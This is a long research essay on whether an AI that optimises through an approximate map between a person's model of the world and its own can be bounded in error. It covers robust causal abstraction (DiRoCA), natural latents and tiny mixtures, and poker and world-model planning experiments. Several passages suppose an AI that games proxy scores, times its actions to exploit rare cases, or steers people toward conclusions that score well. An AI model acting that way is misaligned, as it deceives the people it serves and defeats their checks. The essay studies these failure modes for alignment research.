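A count of successes is only as reliable as the method used to detect failures. When a trial reports that a drug had no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If testers judged the room by its occupant's complaints, they would record a success when the occupant had passed out.

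The mix of trials matters too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule applies to subgroups of patients, each with its own sample size. If only 30 of 3,000 trials in the room took place on freezing nights, the limit is 0.1% overall but 10% for freezing nights. These are upper limits, and treating them as estimates can make an event that nobody has observed look more common than it is.

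### Searching for large errors

Engineers can search for the worst action directly instead of sampling, and they can use the AI itself to do it. In the room example, an AI that minimises cost finds the superheated corner on its first attempt, while random trials would take 100 attempts on average.

The two-epsilon theorem needs an upper bound on the worst-case error, but a search gives only a lower bound. If the largest error a search finds is 3, the worst-case error is at least 3.

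How close a search comes to the worst case depends on its method. Many searches adjust an action in small steps, each in whichever direction increases the error. Suppose the occupant doesn't notice temperature differences of less than 2 degrees. Starting from even heat, no small adjustment changes the error, so the search stops, even though a much larger change would lead to the superheated corner. Similarly, opponents trained to look for weaknesses in strong Go programs found ones that ordinary play hadn't exposed. A search that finds no large error is therefore reassuring only about AIs that search in the same way as the testers and no harder.

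### Assuming that the error is smooth

If similar actions have similar errors, each test also provides information about untested actions nearby. Let K be the most that the error can change per unit of distance between actions, and let r be the greatest distance from any available action to the nearest tested one. Then

worst-case error ≤ largest error found in the tests + K × r.

For example, if the error changes by at most 0.5 per degree and every possible heat pattern is within 1 degree of a tested one, no error can exceed the largest tested error by more than 0.5.

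This is a true upper limit, but covering the possibilities takes far too many tests. With the mean temperature fixed, 19 of the room's 20 cells can vary freely. Trying every combination of ten temperatures per cell takes 10¹⁹ tests, or about 300 million years at a thousand tests per second.

K is also hard to establish, because it is itself a worst case. Tests show how quickly the error changed between the tested points, but it may change faster elsewhere. The error can jump when pipes freeze or a person loses consciousness, and then no modest K is correct. Assuming smoothness is reasonable when K comes from the physics or the design of the map, but weak when K comes from the same tests whose results it is supposed to extend.

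### Checking every case

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds in every case a formal description allows. For two causal models with finitely many states, brute force can find the worst case. Zennaro and colleagues' 2023 paper on information loss gives an algorithm that computes the consistency error for every pair of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables, with one set as the intervention and the other as the outcome, and returns the largest error.

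The number of intervention-outcome pairs grows exponentially with the number of high-level variables, n. Zennaro and colleagues estimate it at about 2²ⁿ. A closer count is 3ⁿ, because each variable can be part of the intervention, part of the outcome or neither. For 20 variables, this is about 3.5 billion pairs. Each comparison also has to cover every low-level setting. If each of the room's 20 cells can have ten temperatures, checking the effect of temperature on comfort alone involves 10²⁰ settings.

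A version that needs less computation checks only the effect of each variable's direct causes, with one comparison per variable. But the paper shows that the errors of separate steps don't determine the error of a longer chain, so good results on each step don't guarantee a good result for the whole abstraction.

Covering a wide range of interventions can also make an abstraction less accurate on the relevant ones. In one of the paper's simulations, a laboratory chooses among candidate abstractions for predicting how the environment affects lung cancer. For one setting of the environment, the laboratory's own model gives a cancer rate of 45%. The abstraction that did best over a broad set of interventions gave 19%, while one chosen for the relevant interventions alone gave 56%, less than half as far off.

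Proofs can sometimes replace enumeration, but published ones cover only narrow cases. Certificates for image classifiers typically guarantee that the predicted label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than a given size. The January 2026 version of *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* certifies the error of a learned abstraction, but only for linear maps. It also assumes a known intervention map and causal graphs that are known or accurately estimated.

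More computing power would extend what can be proved, but the proofs would still depend on the models. If the low-level model leaves out the carbon monoxide from a gas stove, the stove can poison the occupant even if the proof that the room is safe contains no errors.

### Training against the worst environment

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* combines a worst-case search, a smoothness bound and a proof. It addresses changes in the environment, meaning the probability distribution of a causal model's outside factors. For example, an abstraction learned during a mild winter may fail in a harsh one. Exact abstraction, as usually defined, assumes one fixed environment. The paper instead requires consistency in all environments close to the observed one. Requiring consistency in every possible environment would be safer, but nobody could collect the data to learn such an abstraction.

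The method, DiRoCA, starts with data from a single environment for each model. It subtracts the causal equations' predictions from the recorded values. The remainders are estimates of the outside factors, and together they form the estimated environment.

It then draws a ball around this estimate, containing every environment within a chosen radius ε, measured in Wasserstein 2-distance. In practice, an adversary may shift the N recorded samples as long as the root mean square shift is at most ε. It can move every sample by ε, or move one sample by ε√N and leave the rest unchanged. With ε = 0.11 and 10,000 samples, a single sample could move by 11 units.

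If extreme values of the outside factors are rare enough, a theorem gives a radius at which the ball contains the true environment with any desired probability. When the larger model has d > 2 variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. Halving the radius takes 64 times as much data for a model with six variables, and about 10⁹²⁵ times as much for the paper's image experiment, where the low-level model has 3,072 variables. The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown true environment. The researchers set these by hand, at 1 for the simple models and at up to 1,000 for the complex ones, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the radii in the experiments.

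The objective is to find the matrix T, which serves as the state map, that minimises

max over environments in the ball of ( average over interventions of the squared mismatch ).

The mismatch is the difference between the two routes to a high-level result, taken over all the samples. Training alternates between the adversary, which shifts the outside factors to increase the mismatch, and the map, which adjusts to reduce it.

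For any T, the paper proves that this worst case is at most

average over interventions i of ( r_h + m(i) + r_ℓ × ‖T‖ )².

Here m(i) is the mismatch on the recorded data, r_ℓ and r_h are the adversary's total budgets for shifting the low-level and high-level samples, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a change in its input. ‖T‖ plays the role of K in the smoothness bound, and one can compute ‖T‖ exactly because T is a known matrix. If the recorded mismatch is 3, both budgets are 1 and ‖T‖ is 2, the squared mismatch can rise from 9 to at most (1 + 3 + 2)² = 36. The formula adds each shift directly to a variable's value without passing it on to variables further down the causal chain, so the budgets must allow for any amplification along the chain.

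The paper's objective takes the worst case over environments but, to keep computation practical, only the average over interventions. Interventions are the wrong thing to average over when an AI selects them. The proof derives a separate bound for each intervention before averaging, so taking the largest of these bounds instead of their average would give a worst case over both environments and interventions. That bound would still cover only the listed interventions, of which there were at most 21 in the paper's lung cancer models.

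### How the robust maps performed

The researchers compared DiRoCA with an otherwise identical method whose radius is zero. They added random noise to the test data and measured the average error. The table gives results with noise added to all the data, and errors can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Radius of zero | Prescribed radius | Best radius tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer, 3 variables | 6.74 | 11.28 | 2.37 |
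| Lung cancer diagnosis, linear | 64.7 | 61.9 | 23.0 |
| Lung cancer diagnosis, nonlinear | 877 | 808 | 122 |
| Battery manufacturing | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Images of coloured digits | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |

Robust training clearly helped with the images and, at the best radius, with the three medical models. The battery results vary too much to separate the methods, with standard deviations of around 150. Robust training slightly increased error on clean data from the linear models. In the smoking example, the error without noise was 1.25 for a radius of zero and 1.74 for the radius that did best under noise.

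The prescribed radius performed much worse. It made the smoking model worse than no robustness did, and in a version of the linear diagnosis test that used raw samples instead of fitted normal distributions, it raised the error from 1,291 to 2,928. A radius of 1 gave 1,385 in the same test. An intermediate radius shouldn't be so much worse than both a smaller and a larger one, so the training procedure probably failed to find the best map. The best radius was picked by its results in each setting, so nobody could have known it before testing with the noise.

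These experiments also don't test the guarantee itself, which concerns the most damaging shift in the ball. The noise was random, and the scores are averages over interventions.

### Environments that an optimiser brings about

The guarantee covers an environment that an AI creates only if that environment lies inside the ball. The theorem for choosing the radius gives no reason to expect this, because it allows only for sampling error, so that the ball contains the environment the data came from. As the data grows, the prescribed radius shrinks toward zero, and so does the protection against later changes. An AI that redesigns a building's heating can move the outside factors far from anything in the records, however many records there are.

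An AI can also leave the environment unchanged and choose when to act. In the building with 100 heating ducts, the AI uses each duct only on the mornings when that duct is blocked. The duct is therefore always blocked when the AI uses it, although the records show a blockage on 1% of mornings. If the data codes an open duct as 0 and a blocked one as 1, the recorded environment and the one the AI acts in are about 1.4 apart, so the ball needs a radius of at least 1.4 to include both. The proof allows a different shift for each intervention, so a ball that large would cover this behaviour. But the engineers would have to choose the radius based on what the AI can do, which they can't learn from the duct data.

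### Outcomes without a human verdict

All these methods need something to compare the map with. For consistency error, that is the other model's prediction, so anyone with both models and both maps can in principle compute it. But nobody has a written copy of a person's model of the world. John Wentworth notes in *The Pointers Problem* that designers and AIs see only a person's behaviour and possibly the physical system that produces it.

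Translation error is the gap between the value the map assigns to an outcome and its actual value, so there must be a true verdict on every outcome the AI could cause. Some verdicts exist but can't be learned. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. People's choices don't always reveal the verdict either, because they can value the happiness of strangers whom nothing they do will affect. In such cases, a bound on translation error could be true even though nobody could check it.

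People may have no verdict on other outcomes. A premodern physician had no concept of a gene, and so had no settled opinion on whether parents should edit their children's genes. People today may likewise have no settled opinion on states that only a very capable AI could bring about. Wentworth doubts that a true value always exists, because some of the variables people care about, like the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing in the world. The familiar worry that an AI will optimise people's estimates instead of their values assumes that there is a real value for the estimates to differ from.

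This affects the definition of the bound as well as its measurement. The worst-case translation error is a maximum over all contexts and available actions. If the true value V doesn't exist for some action, the maximum doesn't exist either. Excluding such actions makes the bound well defined, but it then applies only to an AI that can't take them.

One response is that the verdict on an unfamiliar outcome is the one people would reach after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Philosophers have long defended related accounts of value that appeal to the judgment of an ideally informed adviser. This view is attractive in the case of the physician, who could form an opinion about gene editing after a few years of genetics lessons. He would probably approve of preventing a fatal childhood disease for much the same reasons that he already wanted to cure one.

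But reflection may not lead to a single answer. The physician's opinion could depend on who taught him, which arguments he heard first and which of his religious beliefs he kept after the lessons. Choosing one way of reflecting over another is itself a value judgment. The AI also doesn't have the final verdict, so it has to predict what people would conclude. That prediction is another approximate map, and the AI's search could again favour its errors. If the AI also teaches people, it can steer them toward the conclusions that score best.

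The force of the reply depends on how far the answers diverge. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same verdict, V is well defined and the bound makes sense again, though someone still has to establish it. If the verdicts differ, one can require the map to be close to all the defensible ones, and their spread then sets a minimum for the error. For example, if they range from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale, the best score to assign is 5, which is 2 away from either extreme. The two-epsilon theorem then can't guarantee a regret below 4, however accurate the AI's model of the world is.

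## Do concepts shared by humans and AIs avoid the problem?

Matching an AI's model to a person's would be easier if the concepts people care about weren't unique to people. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are worth having, so very different minds arrive at roughly the same ones. If health is such a concept, a capable AI will have its own version of it, and the state map only has to match that version to the person's. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) quotes AI safety researcher Nate Soares's summary of the hope, which is that someone who understood the common format of concepts could use it to understand an AI's concepts and perhaps select the ones it should optimise for. Soares thought this addressed the real problem but doubted the research would succeed.

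There is good evidence that different learners often form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Neural networks also appear to represent many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have merged separate networks. But this general tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is shared, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a concept can be translated from one learner to another.

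### Natural latents

In their setting, two agents make exactly the same predictions about observable parts of the world (X₁, X₂ and possibly more) but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose one agent is a person and the other an AI. The aim is to find out when the AI's latent variable must determine the person's, whichever latent variable the AI uses.

A latent variable mediates between two observables, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent given its value. The latent variable then contains all the information that either observable gives about the other. For example, the bias of a die mediates between separate rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.

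A latent variable is redundant if any single observable is enough to work out its value. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a picture of it, because any patch reveals the colour.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be measured from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one. Total cholesterol is not a natural latent over HDL and LDL, because HDL alone is not enough to work out the total. A room's mean temperature is close to a natural latent if a fan spreads the heat, but not if one corner is superheated, because then the mean can't be worked out from any single cell.

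### Why translation works

The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that the two observables are independent given M, and suppose each observable alone determines R. Since R is a function of X₁ and also of X₂, R must be independent of itself given M. Only a constant is independent of itself, so M fixes the value of R.

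The theorem applies to the person and the AI if the AI's latent variable mediates, meaning that it fully explains how the two observables are related. If the person's concept is redundant, the AI's latent variable determines it. The AI's latent variable doesn't have to be natural, and it can contain far more detail than the person's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse for concepts that mediate. The AI could use X₁ as its latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or it could use X₂ for the same reason. A concept that can be translated into the AI's terms whichever latent it uses must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. So natural latents are the only mediating concepts that are guaranteed to be translatable.

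The function from the AI's latent variable to the person's is a state map for that one concept. The theorem therefore solves part of Wentworth's pointers problem by proving that something in the AI's model corresponds to the concept, but it doesn't locate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have the hard task of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. Condensation, another formalization of the same hope, has a similar gap. According to *Elementary Condensation*, it defines a good way to divide data into concepts but supplies no algorithm for finding one.

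### Errors averaged over what the agents predict

Natural latents in practice are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that their theorems tolerate small errors. They measure the mediation error, ε_med, by the KL divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the observables are independent given the latent variable. The redundancy error, ε_red, is a conditional entropy, the average number of bits still missing about the concept after someone sees one observable. If H(R | M) is the average number of bits about R still missing after someone learns M, then

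H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

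Nearly all of that error comes from coins that are almost fair. Averaged over every possible coin, the two batches disagree only about 1.8% of the time. But if an AI picks a coin whose bias is within 0.001 of one half, the batches disagree about half the time, and the redundancy error rises to about 1 bit, which is all the information in the majority result. Only one coin in 500 is this close to fair, so picking one takes about nine bits of selection, equivalent to nine yes-or-no decisions.

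Wentworth and Lorell study agents that predict but do not act. Their definitions imply, however, that the original guarantee may no longer apply once an AI acts. Both errors are averages under the distribution that the two agents predict, and an AI's actions can change that distribution. The theorem still holds for the new distribution, but the errors must be recalculated and may be too large for the bound to be useful.

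The redundancy error can change much more in the example of the room at 21 degrees. Suppose the mean temperature has 1,024 possible values, so specifying it takes 10 bits. Suppose also that any single cell reveals the mean exactly unless the heating is uneven, which happens one time in a million. The redundancy error is then at most about 0.00003 bits, but an AI that always heats the room unevenly can raise it to as much as 10 bits.

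*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) limits how quickly the guarantee can weaken. If the original distribution is a mixture that includes the new one with weight α, then

redundancy error under the new distribution ≤ redundancy error under the original ÷ α.

This matches the earlier bound on average error, with 1/α in place of R, the largest factor by which selection raises any action's probability. The post proves the same limit for the mediation error, but only if small changes in the mixture's weights leave that error unchanged to first order. In the room, α is one in a million, so the limit is about 30 bits, which is more information than the temperature contains.

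A stronger condition is that a concept be a good natural latent under every distribution the AI could bring about. The concept would then translate well whatever the AI does. But this is a worst-case requirement, and establishing it involves the same difficulties as establishing a worst-case bound on the map's error. The condition can also fail abruptly. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observes that a phase change in a system changes which variables are its natural latents, as well as their values. An AI that pushes a system through such a change can make the old concept a poor summary of it.

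### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem also assumes that both agents make identical predictions. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), shows that a seemingly small disagreement between the agents' predictions can make their concepts almost completely different.

In one example, a communication channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. If the channel works, X₂ equals X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is random and independent of X₁. One agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, while another assigns the same probability to it working.

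For the agent who trusts the channel, the message is a natural latent because it explains why the input and output match and can be recovered from either one. If the channel were broken, someone who saw only the output would be missing a million bits, but this possibility adds only 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit, to the average error.

The agent who thinks the channel is broken expects the input and output to have almost nothing in common, so the natural latent is a variable that contains no information. If the channel works, this variable leaves a million bits of agreement unexplained, but that again adds only about a billionth of a bit.

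The two agents' predictions differ by a KL divergence of about 50 bits in each direction. One agent assigns a matching input and output a probability of about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and the other assigns about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁵⁰, a ratio of 2⁵⁰. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits, and this gap can be arbitrarily large. With a channel of n bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about n × 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m, and the latents differ by n bits. If m is 100 and n is 2⁵⁰, the errors are smaller than before, but the latents differ by about 10¹⁵ bits.

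A passive observer is unlikely to come across 50 bits of evidence by chance, but 50 bits is a small amount of optimisation. Choosing one option from 2⁵⁰ equally likely ones diverges from the baseline by exactly 50 bits. Choosing one 15-step plan, with ten options at each step, takes nearly 50 bits.

Suppose a person correctly believes that the channel is broken, because only one in 2⁵⁰ of the plans an AI might follow at random would repair it. An AI that searches the plans can find that one. A million-bit message then flows through the channel, and the person's model has no variable for it. If the message affects something people value, a map based on the person's natural latent gives the message no weight. This can happen even if the AI and the person agreed completely about the channel beforehand.

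The post is about two predictors and doesn't draw this conclusion. But the link with optimisation is plausible, because a co-author says in the discussion that the example grew out of a puzzle about how much optimisation a single bit of observation can make possible.

Several commenters doubt that the counterexample matters in practice. One argues that concepts should sometimes change after a small update, as when a short paper reporting a decisive experiment rightly changes how neuroscientists describe the brain. The same commenter questions whether agents trained on slightly different data would differ in this way, and suggests that a realistic agent would keep separate concepts for the working and the broken channel, with a probability for each. These are good reasons to expect two careful observers to understand each other. They are less reassuring when an AI can bring about the rare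 case, because separate concepts help only if the person has thought of that case.

### Proposed repairs

The post on tiny mixtures considers choosing a more robust latent variable. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs one by drawing a new value for each observable, given the values of the others, and using the new values as the latent variable. In the channel example, the amount of information in the two agents' resampled latents still differs by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average.

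A later addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves that some bound of this kind always holds, though it grows with the number of variables. Although 100 bits is much better than a million, it still allows serious misunderstanding. Two agents can differ by 100 bits if one considers an outcome 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other does.

Another repair replaces the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. A theorem that resampling approximately preserves redundancy, with error measured by KL divergence, turned out to be false after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a version with the new measure, in which each error of the resampled latent is at most five times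 the sum of the original errors.

A commenter's explanation of why the first theorem failed applies equally to an AI that acts. The theorem assumed a small average error under the original distribution, but its conclusion was about the resampled distribution. Cases that were rare in the original distribution added little to its average error but could be common after resampling.

Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the two agents in the channel example differ by almost the maximum of 1 bit, so they no longer count as nearly agreeing and the example is no longer a counterexample. But the new measure still gives little weight to rare events. If two distributions differ only in an event of probability p, the divergence is at most p bits. The empty latent's error is therefore at most 2⁻⁵⁰ for the agent who thinks the channel is broken, and the guarantee still doesn't cover an AI that repairs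 the channel.

The post also suggests building the theory around a single true distribution, for which both agents try to find natural latents. This would remove disagreements about the present state of the world, but an AI's actions help determine what the true distribution will be.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls tiny mixtures "the main remaining loophole" and argues that the agents could settle such differences by experiment, because the agents make different predictions. This is convincing for the channel as it stands, since sending one message would show whether the channel works. But an experiment wouldn't show the person what the AI might build tomorrow unless it tried out the AI's plan.

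### The price of a shared concept

The guarantee has another limit, which applies even to a passive observer. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) starts with two observers who both see the same random bit, which is an exact natural latent. If one of them instead sees a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the observations still share 0.955 bits of statistical information. But the two observers can no longer compute anything, apart from constants, that is certain to match, so the exact shared concept disappears.

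*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the next post in the series, asks how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be together. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) imagines two cameras in opposite corners of a room. After someone has watched one camera's feed, the other may still reveal something more about a concept, and the post calls this the remainder. For any concept and any pair of feeds,

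sum of the two remainders = information in the concept about both feeds − information the feeds share + mediation error.

If the feeds have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the concept explains everything they share, the larger of the two remainders is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ). This bound is 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the feeds become nearly identical, but drops to zero when they match exactly. Allowing some mediation error, with the best balance, lowers the larger error to about 0.18 bits when ρ is 0.9 and to about a fifth of a bit as the feeds become nearly identical.

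The post concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will have a remainder relative to the human version. The exact figures depend on normal distributions, but according to the series introduction, the world isn't even approximately normal. The methods also can't handle cases like tiny mixtures.

It is also unclear how much harm a remainder does, because bits don't measure value. Suppose two people each flip the same nearly fair coin a million times to estimate its bias. The remainder is about half a bit, because pooling their flips would halve the variance of either estimate, but the typical error would only fall from 0.0005 to 0.00035, which would rarely matter. In the channel example, by contrast, an error of a billionth of a bit hides a failure that an AI could turn into a million bits.

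### Seeming good and being good

Even if good outcomes form a natural concept, an AI might have other natural concepts that are easy to mistake for it. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that "seems superficially good but is actually bad" is also a natural abstraction. An AI that predicts people well needs a concept like this, for example to foresee which frauds an auditor will miss. If people rate outcomes to pick out the concept of "good", their ratings fit "seems good" at least as well.

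The best reply comes from the same commenter, who guesses that a network may represent "good" much more strongly than "seems good but is bad". Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity that feeds into it, so training would tend to make the network rely on the stronger concept. This might explain why a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels sometimes learns the intended task instead of copying the weaker model's mistakes. The commenter expects that separating the real thing from what only seems like it will be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values". This reply is a conjecture about training and doesn't follow from the theorems on natural latents.

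The theorems do offer some help, because any two exact natural latents over the same observables contain the same information. If comfort is a natural latent over an occupant's complaints and skin temperature, it can be calculated from either one, and under ordinary conditions the two formulas always agree. Either is then a correct translation. But an occupant who has passed out from cold makes no complaints, so only the complaints formula gives a high score. Scoring each outcome by the lower of the two would catch this case, and an AI would have to find an outcome that both formulas wrongly score high. Adding more measurements helps further if they fail in different circumstances, but not if they all depend on what the occupant reports.

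Many human concepts may not be redundant enough for this to work. Another commenter points out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, and that even a large part of a precisely engineered machine may not reveal what the whole machine is doing. A reply calls this an active research topic and suggests requiring only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the concept. It adds that the simple version of this idea fails, because a code can spread information so that any 2% of the parts reveal it while no single part reveals anything.

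Fairness poses the same difficulty as the dog, because no single employee's salary shows whether a company pays its staff fairly. The post's plan is to build richer structures for everyday concepts out of natural latents and then prove similar guarantees for those structures.

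## What have experiments shown?

No published experiment appears to pair a person's causal model with an AI's more detailed one and then optimise through the map between them. The closest evidence comes from programs that plan in a simplified or learned model and then act in the full system, and from programs that search for whatever a learned scoring model rates highest. In these studies, researchers can compare the proxy score with a true score, but nobody can yet compute a true score for human values.

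### Solving a simplified game of poker

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ states. In 2011, that was too many for researchers to solve the game directly, which means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Instead, they sorted hands into buckets of similar strength and solved the smaller game in which players see only the buckets. The sorting is a kind of state map, since many exact hands share one bucket. A program then used the resulting strategy in real poker.

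The standard measure of such a strategy is exploitability: how much more per game an opponent who knew the whole strategy could win against it than against a perfect player. It is measured in thousandths of the big blind, a forced opening bet. A player who folds every hand has an exploitability of 750. Professionals use the rule of thumb that a strong player should win at least 50 of these units per game.

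Measuring how exploitable a poker strategy is by checking every game state would take ten years at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) cut this to about a day on 72 processors, and used their method to track strategies as the solver improved them. The strategies became steadily less exploitable within the simplified game. In real poker, their exploitability fell quickly at first, then rose slowly for the rest of the run. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting, though the solver has no data and is instead adapting ever more closely to an opponent who sees only buckets of hands.

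*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) measured the effect in two simplified games of almost the same size. In the game with ten buckets, exploitability fell to 277 after about 45 minutes and then rose to 305. In the game with 9,000 buckets, where players forget some of what they saw earlier, it fell to 241 within the first hour and then rose to 289. The extra solving made the strategies 10% more exploitable in the first game and 20% more in the second.

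They then repeated the experiment with an opponent who saw the real cards, while the program still saw only buckets. Exploitability fell to about 93 and 61 and levelled off, so the buckets could support far better strategies than the solver had found before. The solver had missed them because it predicted the replies of an opponent who saw only buckets, and such an opponent can't punish every mistake that a real one can. An AI that plans in the human's model faces a similar problem, because a plan that is sound in that model may meet a different response from the world.

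Exploitability is a demanding measure because it assumes an opponent who finds every weakness. In direct play, the less exploitable strategies lost by roughly 25 and 18 units per game to the older strategies built on the same buckets. According to the 2011 paper, an opponent who didn't know a whole strategy in advance was also unlikely to be able to exploit it fully. The poker results therefore show that extra optimisation created weaknesses, but not that ordinary opponents would have found them.

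### Finer models that play worse

*Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested a natural remedy, making the simplified game more detailed, in Leduc hold'em. This game uses two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player holds one private card, and one shared card appears later. The game is small enough to solve exactly, so only the level of detail varied. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In every row, the player knows only one thing about the shared card, which is whether it matches their own.

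| What the player can tell about the private card | Opponent has the same simplified view | Opponent sees the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 756 | 219 |
| Jack or not | 441 | 126 |
| King or not | 272 | 69 |
| King, queen or jack | 360 | 55 |

More detail always helps when the opponent sees the full game, a result that Waugh and colleagues prove in general. But when both players have the simplified view, letting them distinguish queens from jacks raises exploitability from 272 to 360. A player who has a complete view of their own cards but plans against an opponent with a simplified view has an exploitability between 346 and 491. The figure is 219 for a player who at first knows nothing about their private card but plans against an opponent who sees everything.

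Waugh and colleagues explain the reversal with a smaller game. The player chooses A or B, and the opponent has four replies. Against these replies, A gives the player 7, 2, 8 or 0, and B gives 7, 10, 5 or 6. Suppose the player's model contains only the third reply. If the player can choose only B, they expect 5 and will never get less. If they can also choose A, they switch to it because they expect 8, but A is the option that the model overestimates most. A real opponent can answer with the fourth reply, which leaves the player with 0.

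Such reversals seem to be uncommon in full Texas hold'em. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of building buckets in 2011, and with all four, larger simplified games produced less exploitable strategies. The papers don't test whether more detail also delays the point at which further solving starts to raise exploitability. Newer methods learn the simplified game instead of relying on one designed by hand. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solved learned versions of small games and used the resulting strategies in the originals. It found that with enough capacity, the learned version of the card game Goofspiel mirrored the structure of the real one.

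A wrong objective can partly compensate for a wrong model. When Johanson and colleagues gave the winner of each simplified hand a 7% bonus, exploitability in the real game fell from 267 to 261. They suggest that the bonus may have masked some of the errors caused by the buckets. The gain was small, and no one could have relied on it without testing the strategy in the real game.

### Moving knowledge between causal models

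The bandit simulations of Zennaro and colleagues use causal abstraction in the formal sense, but in the opposite direction, from a detailed causal model to a coarse one. An agent learns which actions work in the detailed model, and that knowledge is then transferred to the coarse model through the abstraction. The researchers compared this with learning from scratch in the coarse model, using a standard rule that balances repeating good actions with trying uncertain ones.

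The simplest method transfers only the action the agent considers best. When the abstraction matched the best actions in the two models, regret in the coarse model fell to zero as the agent practised longer in the detailed one. With the exact abstraction that swaps the labels of two treatments, regret didn't fall to zero. More practice can make this case worse, because a well-practised agent always picks the better treatment, which the swapped labels turn into the poorer one. An agent that has practised little sometimes picks the poorer treatment by mistake and so ends up with the better one.

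Another method copies every action the agent took while learning. In one test, the detailed model had three treatments, with average rewards of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.42, and the coarse model had two, with average rewards of 0.45 and 0.55. When the abstraction mapped the best detailed treatment to the worse coarse one, copying did much worse than learning from scratch. Copying did better than learning from scratch when a different abstraction between the same two models mapped the treatments with rewards of 0.62 and 0.42 to the better coarse one.

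Zennaro and colleagues also simulated an email advertising campaign, with a detailed model based on data from Adobe. Its variables were the product, the purpose of the email, the length of the subject line, the template, the sending time and whether the customer clicked. They designed a coarse model of the kind another department might draw up. It ignored the sending time, merged two of the three products and reduced four purposes to two. In 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each, every transfer method did about as well as learning from scratch, or better.

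The abstraction in the advertising case was approximate. Zennaro and colleagues describe its consistency error as moderate, and their error bounds were too loose to rule out even one action. Transferring the best action still worked because the abstraction happened to pair the best action in one model with the best action in the other, and copying worked because the abstraction grouped the two best detailed actions together. The case shows that an approximate abstraction can be good enough, but it doesn't test an AI that chooses, from many implementations, the one that uses the fewest resources.

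### Planning in a learned model of the world

Robotics provides a closer parallel to an AI that plans with an inaccurate causal model. A latent world model is a neural network that predicts a compressed description of a scene after a series of actions, rather than every pixel. A planner searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested whether longer searches give better plans. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process 30 times. After every round, they ran the current plan in a simulator and scored the scene it actually produced, using the same formula as for the predicted score. The difference between the two scores was therefore consistency error, with no translation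 error.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to move through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. During the first 30 rounds, the planner found working plans for 122 of the problems but replaced 64 of them with plans that failed. Whenever the researchers could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

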